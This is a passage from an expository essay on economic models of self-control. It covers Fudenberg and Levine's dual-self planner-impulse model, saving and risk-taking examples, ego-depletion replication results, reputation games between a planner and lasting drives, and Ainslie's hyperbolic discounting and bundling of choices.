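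The proof has two parts. First, no equilibrium can give the planner more than the best solution to the one-person problem, because bringing about any action lowers the planner's payoff by at least C, which is defined as the smallest such loss. Second, no equilibrium can give it less, because the planner could switch to the self-control that brings about the better actions, with a little extra to break ties. The impulse would comply, since it responds only to its current payoffs.

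The condition most open to doubt is that self-control can bring about any action. Fudenberg and Levine note that dropping it would bring their model closer to Bernheim and Rangel's model of addiction, in which a person sometimes enters a "hot" state and takes the drug regardless of what their cooler self wants.

A reputation doesn't help this planner, because each impulse acts after seeing the planner's move, and the planner can't move again in that round. Suppose the planner has saved the nuts on a thousand evenings and the next impulse is certain that it always will. If the planner uses no self-control this time, eating the nuts gives the impulse 4 and leaving them gives it 1, so the impulse eats. Saving the nuts therefore takes as much self-control on the thousand-and-first evening as on the first. In the model, practice doesn't make self-control easier either.

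This planner would therefore never offer the tired person a half-hour on the sofa in exchange for an hour's work. It would either let the person rest or accept a loss of utility to make them work.

### How much to save

Fudenberg and Levine apply the model to a person who lives on their savings. Let y be wealth at the start of a round, a the share saved, and R the factor by which savings grow before the next round. The impulse gets the logarithm of what it spends, ln((1 − a)y). It would like to spend everything, which would give ln y, so the self-control cost is

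γ [ln y − ln((1 − a)y)] = −γ ln(1 − a)

Wealth has dropped out, and the round's payoff after the cost is ln y + (1 + γ) ln(1 − a). Since the problem looks the same to a rich person as to a poor one, the best share to save is constant. Wealth after t rounds is then (Ra)^t y₀, and the discounted sum of all payoffs is

[ln y₀ + (1 + γ) ln(1 − a)] / (1 − δ) + δ ln(Ra) / (1 − δ)²

Setting the derivative with respect to a equal to zero gives (1 + γ)/(1 − a) = δ/((1 − δ)a), and solving for a gives

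a = δ / (1 + γ(1 − δ))

If self-control takes no effort, the person saves a share δ of their wealth. Fudenberg and Levine report that the share saved falls as self-control takes more effort and rises with patience. At δ = 0.95 and γ = 1, the share is 0.95/1.05, or about 90.5%, so the person spends 9.5% of their wealth in each round instead of 5%. In the last column of the table, savings earn 6% a round.

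| Price of self-control, γ | Share of wealth spent each round | Wealth after 20 rounds, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 115 |
| 0.2 | 5.9% | 94 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 43 |
| 4 | 20.8% | 3 |

The planner knowingly overspends, because letting the impulse have a little more now makes the rest easier to protect. This leaves less for later impulses.

### Pocket cash and the bank

Self-control has a cost because it acts on an impulse that wants something now. That impulse doesn't care about later rounds, so the planner can restrict its successors' choices without a self-control cost. Suppose someone with δ = 0.9 and γ = 1 can have either 1 unit of pleasure now or 2 units in the next round. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, less a self-control cost of 1, so they take the 1 unit now. If both rewards are one round further away, today's impulse isn't tempted and there is no self-control cost.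 Waiting is then worth 1.62 against 0.9, so they choose to wait.

Fudenberg and Levine use the dual-self model to explain why people keep money where they can't easily spend it. In each round, a person visits a bank, where there is nothing to buy, and then a nightclub. At the bank, the planner takes exactly as much cash as it would want to spend if self-control took no effort, and the impulse spends it all at the nightclub. The planner never needs willpower, so the 9.5% in the savings example applies only to someone who can spend all their wealth on impulse.

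A person who unexpectedly wins money at the club will spend all of it if the win is no more than γ times their pocket cash. The planner uses self-control only on larger wins. Someone with wealth of $300,000 and δ = 0.999 carries $300, so at γ = 0.35 the limit is $105. If they win $105, they spend $405 that night, and if they win $10,000, they spend about $418 and bank the rest. If the bank credits the $105 to their account instead, they carry an extra ten cents.

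The model uses the difference between pocket cash and wealth to explain a puzzle about risk that the economist Matthew Rabin described in 2000. Many people would refuse a coin toss that either loses them $100 or wins them $105. Standard theory says that people judge such bets by their effect on total wealth. Under this theory, if someone would refuse the bet at any level of wealth up to $350,000, an extra dollar must be worth at least 4.8% less to them after every $205 they gain, and less than a tenth as much once they are $10,000 richer. Rabin calculated that someone like this with $340,000 would also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670, which hardly anyone would do.

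In the dual-self model the two bets draw on different pots of money. The small one draws on pocket cash, x. With logarithmic utility the person refuses it if

(x − 100)(x + 105) < x²

which is true whenever x is below $2,100. The large bet involves wealth, and the same calculation shows that anyone with more than about $4,026 accepts it. So a person with $300 in their pocket and $300,000 in the bank refuses the small bet and takes the large one. This works even if γ is only 0.05, when they would save most of a $105 win, because losing $100 out of $300 hurts too much.

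People who carry little cash for fear of theft would also have to absorb a loss out of that night's spending. But Fudenberg and Levine point out that they would show little aversion to bets with only small gains, because they would treat a small cash win like a win at the bank. The dual-self model makes risk-taking in an experiment depend on how much cash participants have in their wallets and how far away the nearest cash machine is, which Fudenberg and Levine call an unfortunate degree of idiosyncrasy.

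The nightclub calculation can't distinguish this model from its main rival, in which each day's self gives extra weight to the present. If the rival's planner multiplies everything in the future by 1/(1 + γ), both models predict the same choices at the club. The dual-self model's advantage is that it usually gives a single prediction where the rival has several equilibria.

### When the price rises with the temptation

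With a constant γ, the cost of self-control doubles when the temptation doubles. Fudenberg and Levine think it usually rises faster than that. Suppose the cost is the square of the utility given up, and someone is choosing a dessert.

| | Pleasure now | Later benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 0 | 20 |
| Frozen yogurt | 3 | 5 |
| Ice cream | 6 | −10 |

If only broccoli and yogurt are on offer, broccoli is worth 20 − 3² = 11 and yogurt 8, so they eat the broccoli. Adding ice cream raises the temptation to 6. Broccoli is now worth 20 − 6² = −16, yogurt 8 − 3² = −1 and ice cream −4, so they switch to the yogurt. An option they don't choose has changed their choice, which can't happen when the cost is proportional.

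Because the cost of self-control rises faster than the temptation, people should also find it easier to resist a reward they might not get. If the chance of the reward halves, both the temptation and the benefit of waiting halve, but the cost of resisting falls by more than half. In a 1995 experiment by Keren and Roelofsma, people made hypothetical choices between a smaller, earlier sum and a larger, later one. The table shows how many chose the earlier sum, using the amounts that Fudenberg and Levine (2011) converted from Dutch florins in *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*.

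| Choice | Certain to receive it | 50% chance of receiving it |
|---|---|---|
| $175 now, or $192 in four weeks | 82% | 39% |
| $175 in 26 weeks, or $192 in 30 weeks | 37% | 33% |

As the model predicts, uncertainty makes people almost as patient in choices about the present as in choices half a year away. Weber and Chapman didn't find this effect in a later study, but their sample was very small.

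The same reasoning applies to a well-known inconsistency in choices between bets. Baucells and Heukamp offered 221 people either €9 for certain or an 80% chance of €12, and 58% took the certain €9. When the chances were 10% for the €9 and 8% for the €12, only 22% still preferred the €9, although standard theory requires the same choice in both cases. In the model, a near-certain prize tempts the impulse more, so the impulse's caution counts for more. The model also implies that the inconsistency should fade when the prizes are months away, and delaying all payments by three months did cut the share of people who switched from 36% to 22%.

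The 2011 paper tries to explain several such results with one set of parameter values, and it can fit most of them with an interest rate of 1–7% a year, moderate risk aversion and an impulse that lasts a day. Fudenberg and Levine concede that their 2006 version fails here, because people in real experiments are more cautious over small sums than in Rabin's example, and matching that caution would take implausible values. They also now define pocket cash as whatever a person feels entitled to spend on impulse, rather than the notes in a wallet. The new definition is more realistic, but the amount can't be counted.

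### Impulses that look a little way ahead

The 2006 model is sensitive to timing. For example, a commitment takes no self-control if made one round before a temptation but does not help if made in the same round, whether a round lasts a minute or a month. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Variable-Lived Short-Run Selves*, say that empirical work usually sets the round at 24 hours, which makes tomorrow completely different from today.

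Fudenberg and Levine's 2012 model gives the impulse its own discount factor, δμ, where μ is at least 0 and less than 1. One can think of μ as the chance that the present impulse survives into the next round. If μ is 0, the model reduces to the earlier one, and as μ approaches 1, the impulse's preferences approach the planner's. In the revised model, resisting lowers the planner's utility by Γ times the value the impulse loses, including the value it places on later pleasures.

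Suppose a round is a day, δ is 0.999 and δμ is 0.8. If committing today to give up one unit of pleasure every day from now on has a self-control cost of Γ, committing today to start in ten days costs only 0.11Γ, because today's impulse gives pleasure ten days away a weight of 0.8^10. The cost falls gradually as the start date is put off, and a one-day delay doesn't reduce it to zero. Resisting each day's temptation as it comes, without any commitment, costs 200Γ in total.

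The dual-self model explains why a bottle of wine in the house is harder to resist than a single offer of a drink. Let Γ be 1, and suppose the wine is worth 1 to the impulse and the planner counts its harm as 5. Refusing a one-off offer has a self-control cost of 1, which is less than the harm, so the planner refuses. A bottle in the cupboard will still be there tomorrow, so resisting it today only delays the harm. Resisting has a self-control cost of 0.2 a day, and a day's delay is worth only 0.005, so the planner gives in at once.

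The smooth decline fits what people say about waiting for money. In 1995, Myerson and Green asked people how much they would accept now instead of a hypothetical $1,000 later. The implied annual interest rate was 132% for the first week, 41% between one and six months, and 7% between 10 and 25 years. The old model predicts a single drop after the first round and a constant rate after that.

The other change concerns temptations that come close together. Suppose again that the cost of self-control is the square of the temptation. Two temptations are each worth 1 to the impulse and each do 2 units of harm. If they arrive one at a time, resisting costs 1 each, less than the harm, so the planner resists both. If they arrive together, resisting both costs 4 and giving in to both also costs 4, so the planner does best to give in to one, which costs 2 + 1 = 3. In the old model, delaying one temptation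 by a second would change the person's behaviour, which is absurd.

Fudenberg and Levine solve this by treating self-control as drawing on a mental resource that runs down and refills over time. Two temptations a second apart then draw on nearly the same stock, so the person responds to them as if they came together. The stock can also explain why someone resists the bottle for a while and then drinks it, even if they knew from the start they would, because each refusal leaves less of the resource and makes the next one harder. But if the effort of resisting, the running down and the refilling are all proportional, the stock makes no difference to anyone's choices.

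An impulse that lives for several rounds could also learn what to expect from the planner, so reputation might matter again. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in the *Supplement to "Timing and Self-Control"*, avoid this by assuming that the planner commits at the start to its self-control for the impulse's whole life. They acknowledge that without this commitment there can be other equilibria, as in an ordinary repeated game, where the impulse doesn't do what the planner suggests. They set these aside because they think of the impulse as naive and passive, a judgement that the mathematics neither supports nor rules out.

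### Memorised numbers and chocolate cake

The best-known evidence that self-control uses a limited resource comes from *Heart and Mind in Conflict* (1999). Shiv and Fedorikhin asked people to memorise a number, then choose between real chocolate cake and fruit salad before reporting the number. Among those memorising seven digits, 63% chose the cake, compared with 41% of those memorising two. When people chose from photographs of the desserts instead, the shares were 45% and 42%, which is no real difference.

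The dual-self model explains the main result if memorising and resisting draw on the same resource. Suppose using x units of it lowers utility by x²/2, and resisting the cake uses 2 units. Resisting then lowers utility by 2 for someone with nothing else to do. If remembering the number already uses 2 units, resisting raises the total loss from 2 to 8, an increase of 6. Anyone who values the long-run benefit of fruit at more than 2 but less than 6 will therefore switch to cake while remembering the number. Fudenberg and Levine take the result with the photographs as evidence that vivid temptations are stronger, but they have to add this as a separate assumption.

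The rival model could say that memorising makes people care less about the future, so the experiment doesn't favour either model. Fudenberg and Levine suggest a sharper test, which replaces each dessert with a lottery ticket that has a small chance of winning it. If the cost of self-control is rising, more people should then choose fruit.

Later experiments with memory tasks have had mixed results. Ward and Mann (2000) found that a memory load affected self-control in people who were already restraining their eating. Kessler and Meier (2014) had found that a load had a large effect on giving to charity, but they couldn't reproduce it with the same procedure and pool of participants. They suspected that the result depended on where the task fell in a session of unrelated studies. Deck and Jahedi (2015) found that a load impaired multiplication but not addition, so a given load may not be heavy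 enough to matter. None of this refutes the dessert result, and giving to charity is a different choice from eating cake. But a single experiment with a difference of 22 percentage points is weak support for a specific cost function when related experiments have had inconsistent results.

### Does self-control run out?

The resource in the 2012 model is based on psychological research on ego depletion. In a typical experiment, people first do a task that requires self-control, such as resisting biscuits, and then do worse at a second task that also requires it. A 2010 review by Hagger and colleagues put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large.

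Several laboratories then ran the same procedure with plans published in advance. In 2016, Hagger led a project with 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants that found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. In 2021, Vohs and colleagues used two procedures with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants and found an effect of 0.06. At that size, about 52% of people who had just exercised self-control would do worse than the average person who hadn't. Dang and colleagues found an effect of about 0.10 across 12 laboratories the same year.

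Roy Baumeister, who proposed the idea, objected that the 2016 task was a poor way to tire anyone's self-control. In a 2024 review, he and his colleagues say that researchers have firmly established that the effect replicates, and that people conserve their willpower instead of running out of it. The large joint studies are better evidence than the early ones, because the laboratories couldn't leave unwelcome results unpublished. They suggest that if a few minutes of self-control make the next few minutes harder, the effect is small. A stronger effect after a long, hard day is still possible, since none of these experiments lasted that long.

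This damages some parts of the model more than others. The 2006 model needs no stock. A cost that rises with the size of a temptation doesn't require carry-over from one temptation to the next, and the evidence from bets independently supports such a cost. But the model uses carry-over to explain why someone resists the bottle for an hour and then opens it, and the laboratory evidence for carry-over on that timescale is poor.

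### Who wants to be bound?

The 2006 model implies that people with a self-control problem should readily accept limits on their future choices, because today's short-run self doesn't care about those choices. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested the demand for such limits with a bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 of its clients an account that paid no extra interest and locked their money away until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Women who had been more patient about distant choices than about immediate ones in an earlier survey were significantly more likely to open the account. After a year, average balances had risen by 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in the control group, although many of those offered it never opened one.

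Only 28% accepted the commitment account. People have no use for it if they have no self-control problem or if an ordinary account is already hard enough to reach. Others may decline because they might need the money in an emergency or because they don't foresee their own temptation. The 2012 model also allows for the possibility that today's short-run self slightly dislikes a commitment, which gives committing a drawback.

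DellaVigna and colleagues provide another measure in a study of door-to-door fundraising. About a quarter of households avoided the fundraiser when they had the opportunity, and nearly a third did when they could tick a "Do Not Disturb" box. Those who avoided the visit were mainly people who would otherwise have given small amounts. Fudenberg and Levine show that the model can produce this pattern. People who are hardly tempted to give can easily refuse at the door, and people who badly want to give are happy to be at home, so those who take the trouble to avoid the visit are in between. But the model can also produce the opposite pattern, depending on how much people differ, and households may be avoiding an awkward conversation rather than a temptation.

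The model also suggests that government limits on when shops can sell cigarettes could increase smoking. Some smokers buy cigarettes by the pack, although cartons are cheaper, so that they never have many in the house. Fudenberg and Levine point out that if shops could sell cigarettes only on the first day of each month, such smokers might buy cartons and smoke more.

### One brain or two systems

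The brain scans that Fudenberg and Levine cited in 2006 come from a study by McClure and colleagues (2004), in which people chose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. Limbic areas responded more strongly to immediate rewards, while areas of the prefrontal and parietal cortex responded equally at every delay. People tended to choose the later reward when the prefrontal and parietal areas were relatively more active, so the two sets of areas look very much like an impulse and a planner.

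Kable and Glimcher challenged this reading in 2007. They offered people choices between $20 now and a larger sum after a delay of up to six months, and used the choices to work out how much each person valued each delayed sum. Activity in the ventral striatum and two other areas, which McClure and colleagues had linked to immediate rewards, tracked this value at every delay. People usually value immediate rewards more, so an area that simply registers value would respond more strongly to them. On this account, the brain has one scale of value, and no part of it responds only to immediate rewards.

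That finding conflicts with the idea of an impulse blind to the future, but a later experiment fits another part of the model fairly well. Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009) scanned dieters choosing between foods that differed in taste and healthiness. Activity in one area of the prefrontal cortex reflected the value of the food in all the dieters. In those who managed to turn down tasty but unhealthy food, this value signal reflected health as well as taste. A second prefrontal area was more active in these dieters and seemed to adjust the signal. In the dual-self model, too, the planner changes what an option is worth and a single choice follows.

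Psychologists disagree about two-system theories in general. Keren and Schul complained in 2009 that the theories are too vague to test. Melnikoff and Bargh argued in 2018 that features said to go together, such as being fast, unconscious and uncontrollable, often don't. For example, someone can do a thing intentionally but without effort. Evans and Stanovich had already replied to earlier critics in 2013 that most of these features are only typical, and that the real difference is whether a process needs working memory. Shefrin's 2025 paper shows that some economists still find the division useful.

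Despite its name, the dual-self model does not depend on a person actually having two selves. Gul and Pesendorfer started from a single person who would sometimes pay to have a tempting option removed from the menu. They derived a decision rule with a cost of self-control from axioms about how such a person should rank menus. The version of the dual-self model with a constant γ satisfies their axioms. Someone who follows that rule behaves the same way whether they have two selves or one, so no experiment on choices alone could distinguish the two cases.

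## Drives that last longer than one move

In Fudenberg and Levine's 2012 model, an impulse can last beyond the round in which it arises, but it goes along with whatever the planner has committed to. If a lasting drive instead plays strategically against the planner, the planner can threaten to lower its payoffs in later rounds.

### How long a drive has to last

Suppose the planner and a drive play the same simultaneous prisoners' dilemma as before. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets 0. The drive has the same chance of ending after every round, and when it ends, a new drive that knows nothing of its predecessor replaces it. The planner cooperates with each drive until that drive cheats, then cheats it for as long as it lasts.

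Let L be the number of rounds the drive can expect to play, counting the present one. Cooperating gives it 2L. Cheating gives it 3 now and 1 in each of the L − 1 rounds it can expect afterwards, for a total of L + 2. So the threat works if L is at least 2. Since L is 1 divided by the chance that the drive ends after any given round, the drive needs at least an even chance of surviving each round. A drive that lasts four rounds on average gets 8 from cooperating and 6 from cheating.

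Mailath and Samuelson note that a discount factor can represent either patience or the chance that the game continues. If a drive is impatient and may also end, its combined discount factor is the product of the two. A drive that has a 0.8 chance of surviving to the next round and values that round at 0.6 of this one has a combined factor of 0.48, so it cheats.

The planner is also tempted to cheat. Cheating a cooperative drive gains it 1, and any punishment ends with that drive because the next one won't know what happened. The planner still cooperates if its discount factor times the drive's survival chance is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.9, this means the drive has to last at least 2.25 rounds on average. No record needs to pass between drives, because the current drive can respond to the planner's earlier moves.

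If both sides know when the drive will end, cooperation fails in the last round and therefore in every round before it, as in other games with a known end. A drive that will certainly last exactly ten rounds cheats from the first round, while one that lasts only two rounds on average, with no fixed end, can cooperate. So hunger an hour before a fixed lunch may be harder to bargain with than restlessness that could pass at any time.

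### Why a patient opponent can be harder to persuade

The 1989 reputation theorem fails for a drive that cares about the future. Mailath and Samuelson show why with a game in which the long-lived player chooses the row. They leave one payoff unspecified, which is set to −7 here.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −7, 9 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The long-lived player would like to commit to T, because its opponent's best response is then L and both get 10. Suppose the opponent thinks the long-lived player has an 80% chance of being ordinary, a 10% chance of always playing T, and a 10% chance of being a punisher. The punisher plays T as long as the opponent alternates between L and R, starting with L, and plays B forever after any departure.

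In one equilibrium the long-lived player chooses T in every round and the opponent follows the pattern. The opponent is certain that it will face T, so in an R round it gets 9 and could get 10 by playing L. But if it played L, it would have a 10% chance of meeting the punisher and getting at most 1 a round from then on. It can expect about 9.1 a round if it departs from the pattern, compared with 9.5 if it keeps to it. The long-lived player averages 1.5 instead of 10, and it can't prove that it is harmless because all three types behave identically as long as nobody departs from the pattern.

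A short-lived opponent would take the 10. With these numbers, the opponent keeps to the pattern only if its discount factor is at least about 0.65, equivalent to an expected life of just under three rounds. So a drive that lasts long enough to respond to threats can also be too wary to respond to good treatment. Similarly, workers on piece rates sometimes hold back because a very good week may lead the employer to cut the rate. In the tired-afternoon story, a lasting weariness might resist on alternate days, even though the planner always rests at four, in case giving way every day led the planner to ask for more.

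The opponent may hold back even if it doesn't suspect a punisher. *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent* (Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues, 1996) constructs an equilibrium in which the player is either ordinary or, with a chance of 1 in 1,000, committed. The opponent holds back because it fears how the ordinary player would react. Even if the ordinary player is far more patient than its opponent, it gets 1 a round, where commitment would give it 2.

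### What removes the fear

Schmidt (1993), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, found that a player can again secure its commitment payoff if the committed action holds the opponent to its minmax payoff, because the opponent then risks nothing worse by giving in.

The chain store is such a game, because an entrant facing a certain price war can do no better than stay out and get 0. Suppose the incumbent faces the same rival in every round. The rival loses 1 in each round that it enters and meets a price war. At δ = 0.9, losing six rounds is worthwhile if the incumbent accommodates forever afterwards, but losing seven is not. The rival will therefore enter only if it sees a real chance that the incumbent will give in within that time. If the incumbent keeps fighting, the rival's expectation turns out wrong, and by the counting argument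 of the 1989 proof that can happen only a limited number of times.

The limit grows with the rival's patience. At δ = 0.99 the rival could bear 68 lost rounds, so the incumbent has to be much more patient than the rival for its early losses not to matter. Schmidt also proves that the condition is necessary whenever the long-lived player's commitment payoff is better than its minmax payoff. Any such game that fails the condition has a bad equilibrium under some small doubt about types, however patient the long-lived player is.

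Against a lasting opponent, a planner can rely more easily on a reputation for toughness than on one for kindness. In the product-choice game, high effort gives a trusting customer 3, well above her minmax payoff of 1, so Schmidt's theorem doesn't apply. *Reputation in Perturbed Repeated Games* (Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas, 1996) gives a weaker guarantee for games in general. The guarantee is the lowest payoff the long-lived player can get from its committed action when the opponent's reply gives the opponent at least its minmax payoff. A customer who distrusts a hard-working firm still gets 2, so the firm's guarantee is 0, which is useless.

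Celentani and colleagues found that noise can also remove the fear. Suppose the long-lived player sees only an unreliable sign of what the opponent did, and any sign can follow any action. Every punishment and reward in its strategy will then sometimes happen by accident, so the opponent learns how the long-lived player reacts without testing it. This noise about the opponent's actions helps the long-lived player's reputation, whereas the noise discussed earlier, about the long-lived player's own actions, wore it away.

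The long-lived player can do better than it would by committing to any single action. In the prisoners' dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, a very patient planner facing a patient drive gets close to 2.5 if slips are rare. The drive always cooperates, and the planner alternates between cooperating and cheating. This leaves the drive with an average of 1, the same as if both always cheated. The planner exploits the drive's patience, since a drive that plays only once would never cooperate in this game.

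The result has two drawbacks. The drive must believe that almost any strategy with limited memory is possible, and the planner must be more patient the rarer the slips are. Celentani and colleagues say their result is most relevant when there is significant noise. In a mind, a slip might be an afternoon when coffee happens to lift the tiredness and the planner rests at four anyway.

Thomas and Evans (1997), in *Reputation and Experimentation in Repeated Games With Two Long-Run Players*, rely on a harsher commitment type. In the game above, it would play B for one round and then T for as long as the opponent plays L. After the first R it would play B for two rounds before returning to T, after the next R for three rounds, and so on. An opponent that keeps answering T with R gets 1 a round for longer and longer stretches, each followed by a single round of 9. Over the ninth stretch and the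 round of 9 after it, the opponent averages 1.8 a round, so it loses very little by trying L to see what happens. If the opponent is patient and the long-lived player is much more patient, the long-lived player can secure almost the highest payoff it can get while the opponent still gets at least its minmax.

Mailath and Samuelson point out that no machine with a finite number of states could carry out punishments that grow without limit. A planner would have trouble with them too, because the planner also has to endure the growing penalty for a lapse.

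### Two equally patient players

All of these results require the player with the reputation to be much more patient than its opponent. Without that advantage, reputation can fail even when both players want the same thing. Suppose both players get 1 if they both choose B and 0 otherwise, and each has a small chance of being committed to B. Wolitzky reports that when commitment is rare enough and both players are patient enough, there are equilibria in which both get almost nothing.

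One player can persuade the other only by repeatedly choosing B for no reward, and the time it is willing to spend doing so is proportional to how convinced the other must be before giving in. Making both players more patient doesn't give the persuader an advantage. In *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games*, Thomas and Cripps (1997) proved that a similar failure can occur when only one player might be committed, leaving that player close to its minmax payoff.

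Atakan and Ekmekci (2009) show in *Reputation with Long Run Players and Imperfect Observation* that, in some classes of games, a patient player can again secure its best payoff against an equally patient opponent if it sees the opponent's actions imperfectly.

### Lives that overlap

So far, each drive has ended before the next began. If the players' lifetimes overlap, a player that will soon leave can still have a reason to behave well, because a younger player will be there to repay it.

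Suppose everyone lives for two rounds, and in each round a young player meets an old one in the same prisoners' dilemma. Old players always cheat, since they have no future. Young players cooperate with an old player that followed this rule when young, and cheat one that didn't. A young player that follows the rule gets 0 now, because its old partner cheats it, and 3 in old age. If it cheats, it gets 1 now and 1 later. So it cooperates as long as it values the later round at least half as much as the present one. As in a pension system, each generation supports the one before it and is supported by the one after.

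The economist Jacques Crémer analysed such arrangements in organisations in 1986. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, then proved a folk theorem, which states that almost any outcome that benefits everyone can be an equilibrium if lives and overlaps are long enough. Ordinary folk theorems usually need an assumption about payoffs to ensure that players can reward those who carried out a punishment without also rewarding the culprit. Kandori's construction avoids this assumption because the punishers receive their reward after the culprit has died.

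It is hard to see how tonight's irritability could reward this afternoon's tiredness for cooperating, but the planner outlives every drive and can give the reward itself. This makes some cooperation possible even when a drive's last round is known. Suppose each drive lasts exactly three rounds and later drives know how the planner treated earlier ones. The planner and the drive both cooperate for two rounds, and in the third the planner cooperates while the drive cheats. The drive gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, whereas cheating earlier would give it at most 6. The planner gets 2, 2 and 0, which is better than the 1 per round it would get if everyone cheated. At δ = 0.9, it does better by accepting the 0 than by cheating in the last round and losing the cooperation of later drives. If drives lasted only two rounds, the planner would get 2 and 0, which is no better on average than if everyone cheated,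 so the arrangement would break down.

These schemes work only if someone knows something about the past, though perhaps not much. In Li and Lukyanov's *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), each person plays once when young and once when old, always with a stranger. Cheating a cooperative partner leaves a mark that only the next partner sees. Some people are honest, cooperating with anyone unmarked and cheating anyone marked. The rest are strategic and differ in how much being cheated hurts them. Strategic old players always cheat, so the only open question is what strategic young players do.

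If cheating a cooperator yields 1.5 and mutual cooperation yields 1, no strategic young player cooperates with an unmarked partner when a third or less of the population is honest, and all of them do when half or more is. When 40% of the population is honest, about 41% of strategic young players cooperate. If cheating a cooperator yields 3 instead and 60% of the population is honest, either all or none of them may cooperate, depending on what they expect of each other. Cooperation collapses if they expect fewer than about 24% of them to cooperate.

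Forgiveness can undermine cooperation in this model. When 40% of people are honest, strategic players stop cooperating altogether if one mark in six disappears before the next match. A mind that forgets broken bargains that often might have the same problem.

Longer lives can also reduce cooperation if players control their own records. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024), Pei proves that players who live long enough and can hide past signals will almost always cheat in the prisoners' dilemma. Older players with nearly perfect records have almost nothing left to gain by cooperating, and they can erase the evidence when they cheat.

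### Telling an impulse from a lasting drive

Which of these results applies to a drive depends on how many rounds the drive lasts, and so on how quickly the planner can respond. A craving that lasts twenty minutes gets about four rounds if the planner can respond every five minutes, but only one if the planner responds at bedtime. The result also depends on the drive's gain from cheating and its loss in each later round, both of which are 1 in the prisoners' dilemma. In general, to be deterred from cheating, the drive must expect enough later rounds for its total loss to at least equal its gain. If cheating gained it 3 and lost it 1 in each later round, it would have to last four rounds.

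Recurring drives such as hunger need a different measure. Celentani and colleagues suggest treating a less patient opponent as one of several players who take turns. If hunger acts in every seventh round and δ is 0.9 per round, a payoff at its next turn counts for 0.48 as much as the same payoff now. That is slightly too little for the threat in the prisoners' dilemma to work, even if hunger keeps returning forever.

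An experiment could test whether a drive looks ahead by promising the same reward at different times. Someone could promise a tired person a rest either before the tiredness would normally lift or the next morning, and see whether the tiredness eases. A one-round impulse should respond only to the early rest, while a lasting drive should respond somewhat to both. Watching how a drive responds to past treatment can't settle the question, because a one-round impulse with access to a record responds to the past too. The experiment's result would still be hard to interpret, because the planner also wants the rest tomorrow, and a person who is trying harder can look much like one who is less tired.

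Ambition is even harder to model this way, because it can last for decades and may be as patient as the planner. The theorems about a patient player facing a less patient one would then not protect the planner, and it might be unclear which of the two players was the planner.

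## Personal rules: present choices as precedents for later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes a person as a succession of selves, with no lasting planner. Each self controls the choice of one moment, prefers its rewards soon, and cares somewhat about what comes later. A "planner" is just whichever of two competing interests is longer-term. *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) gives the example of an ill-advised practical joke. The wish to play it is an impulse compared with the wish to keep one's friends, but it has to act as a planner towards the urge to spring the joke too early.

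Each successive self moves only once, like a customer in the product-choice game, but it cares what later selves do because it values their rewards too. Ainslie argues that this concern can produce self-control if each self treats its own choice as a sign of what later selves will choose.

### Why people change their minds as a reward comes near

Ainslie starts from a formula for what a delayed reward is worth now:

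V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. With k = 1 per day, a reward loses half its value if it is one day away and three quarters if it is three days away. Each further day takes off a smaller percentage of the remaining value, so moving the reward from ten days away to eleven takes off only about 8%. Exponential discounting, described by the discount factor δ, takes off the same percentage for every extra day.

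Suppose someone with k = 1 can have 30 now or 100 in three days. The 100 is worth 100/4 = 25 to her, so she takes the 30. Ten days earlier she would have chosen to wait, because 30 in ten days was worth 2.7 and 100 in thirteen days was worth 7.1. She prefers the larger reward until about seven hours before the smaller one arrives, then changes her mind without learning anything new. An exponential discounter never does this, because the ratio between the two values stays the same as the rewards get closer.

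Experimenters have found such reversals in people and in pigeons. Ainslie showed in 1974 that pigeons will even peck a key whose only effect is to prevent them from being offered the choice later. Many economists attribute the reversals to aroused appetite, but reversals also occur when the earlier reward is too distant to arouse much appetite. Some people prefer $50 in one year to $100 in three years, but do not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six.

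However, Ainslie (2021) reports in *Willpower with and without effort* that exponential curves fit the financial choices of about half of people better than hyperbolic curves do. He thinks these people started life with a hyperbolic curve and learned to compensate for it. That may be right, since young children and animals show the hyperbolic pattern, but his explanation makes the theory hard to refute with evidence from adults.

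### Choosing for several occasions at once

Now suppose the same choice comes up three times, ten days apart, and she has to pick one policy for all three. Always taking the smaller reward is worth

30 + 30/11 + 30/21 = 34.2

and always waiting is worth

100/4 + 100/14 + 100/24 = 36.3

So she decides to wait, although waiting is worth less on the first occasion taken alone. The later occasions change her decision because their rewards are all so far away that three extra days matter little and size matters a lot. Psychologists call this effect bundling. With only two occasions, always taking the smaller reward would be worth slightly more, 32.7 against 32.1.

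The reversal requires a self that cares about the later occasions. A self that cares only about the present episode compares just the first term in each sum, 30 against 25, and takes the 30 whatever the policy. Bundling therefore can't restrain the completely short-sighted impulse in Fudenberg and Levine's 2006 model.

Exponential discounting doesn't produce the reversal either. An exponential discounter who values 100 in three days at 25 discounts a reward by 37% for each day of delay. She values three smaller rewards at 30.3 and three larger ones at 25.2. Adding more occasions multiplies both sums by the same number, so she still prefers the smaller rewards.

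Economists often use a compromise called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of every delayed reward by one fixed factor and then discounts exponentially. Ainslie argues that it hardly produces bundling, but this depends on the numbers. If the fixed factor is 0.25 and there is no further discounting, waiting is worth more in the three-occasion comparison, by 75 to 45. If the factor is 0.49 and rewards also lose 20% of their value each day, taking the smaller reward is worth more, by 31.7 to 28.1. Bundling therefore works in this model only for people who are already patient about distant rewards, and Ainslie thinks a theory of self-control has to explain that patience.

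### Why not make an exception today?

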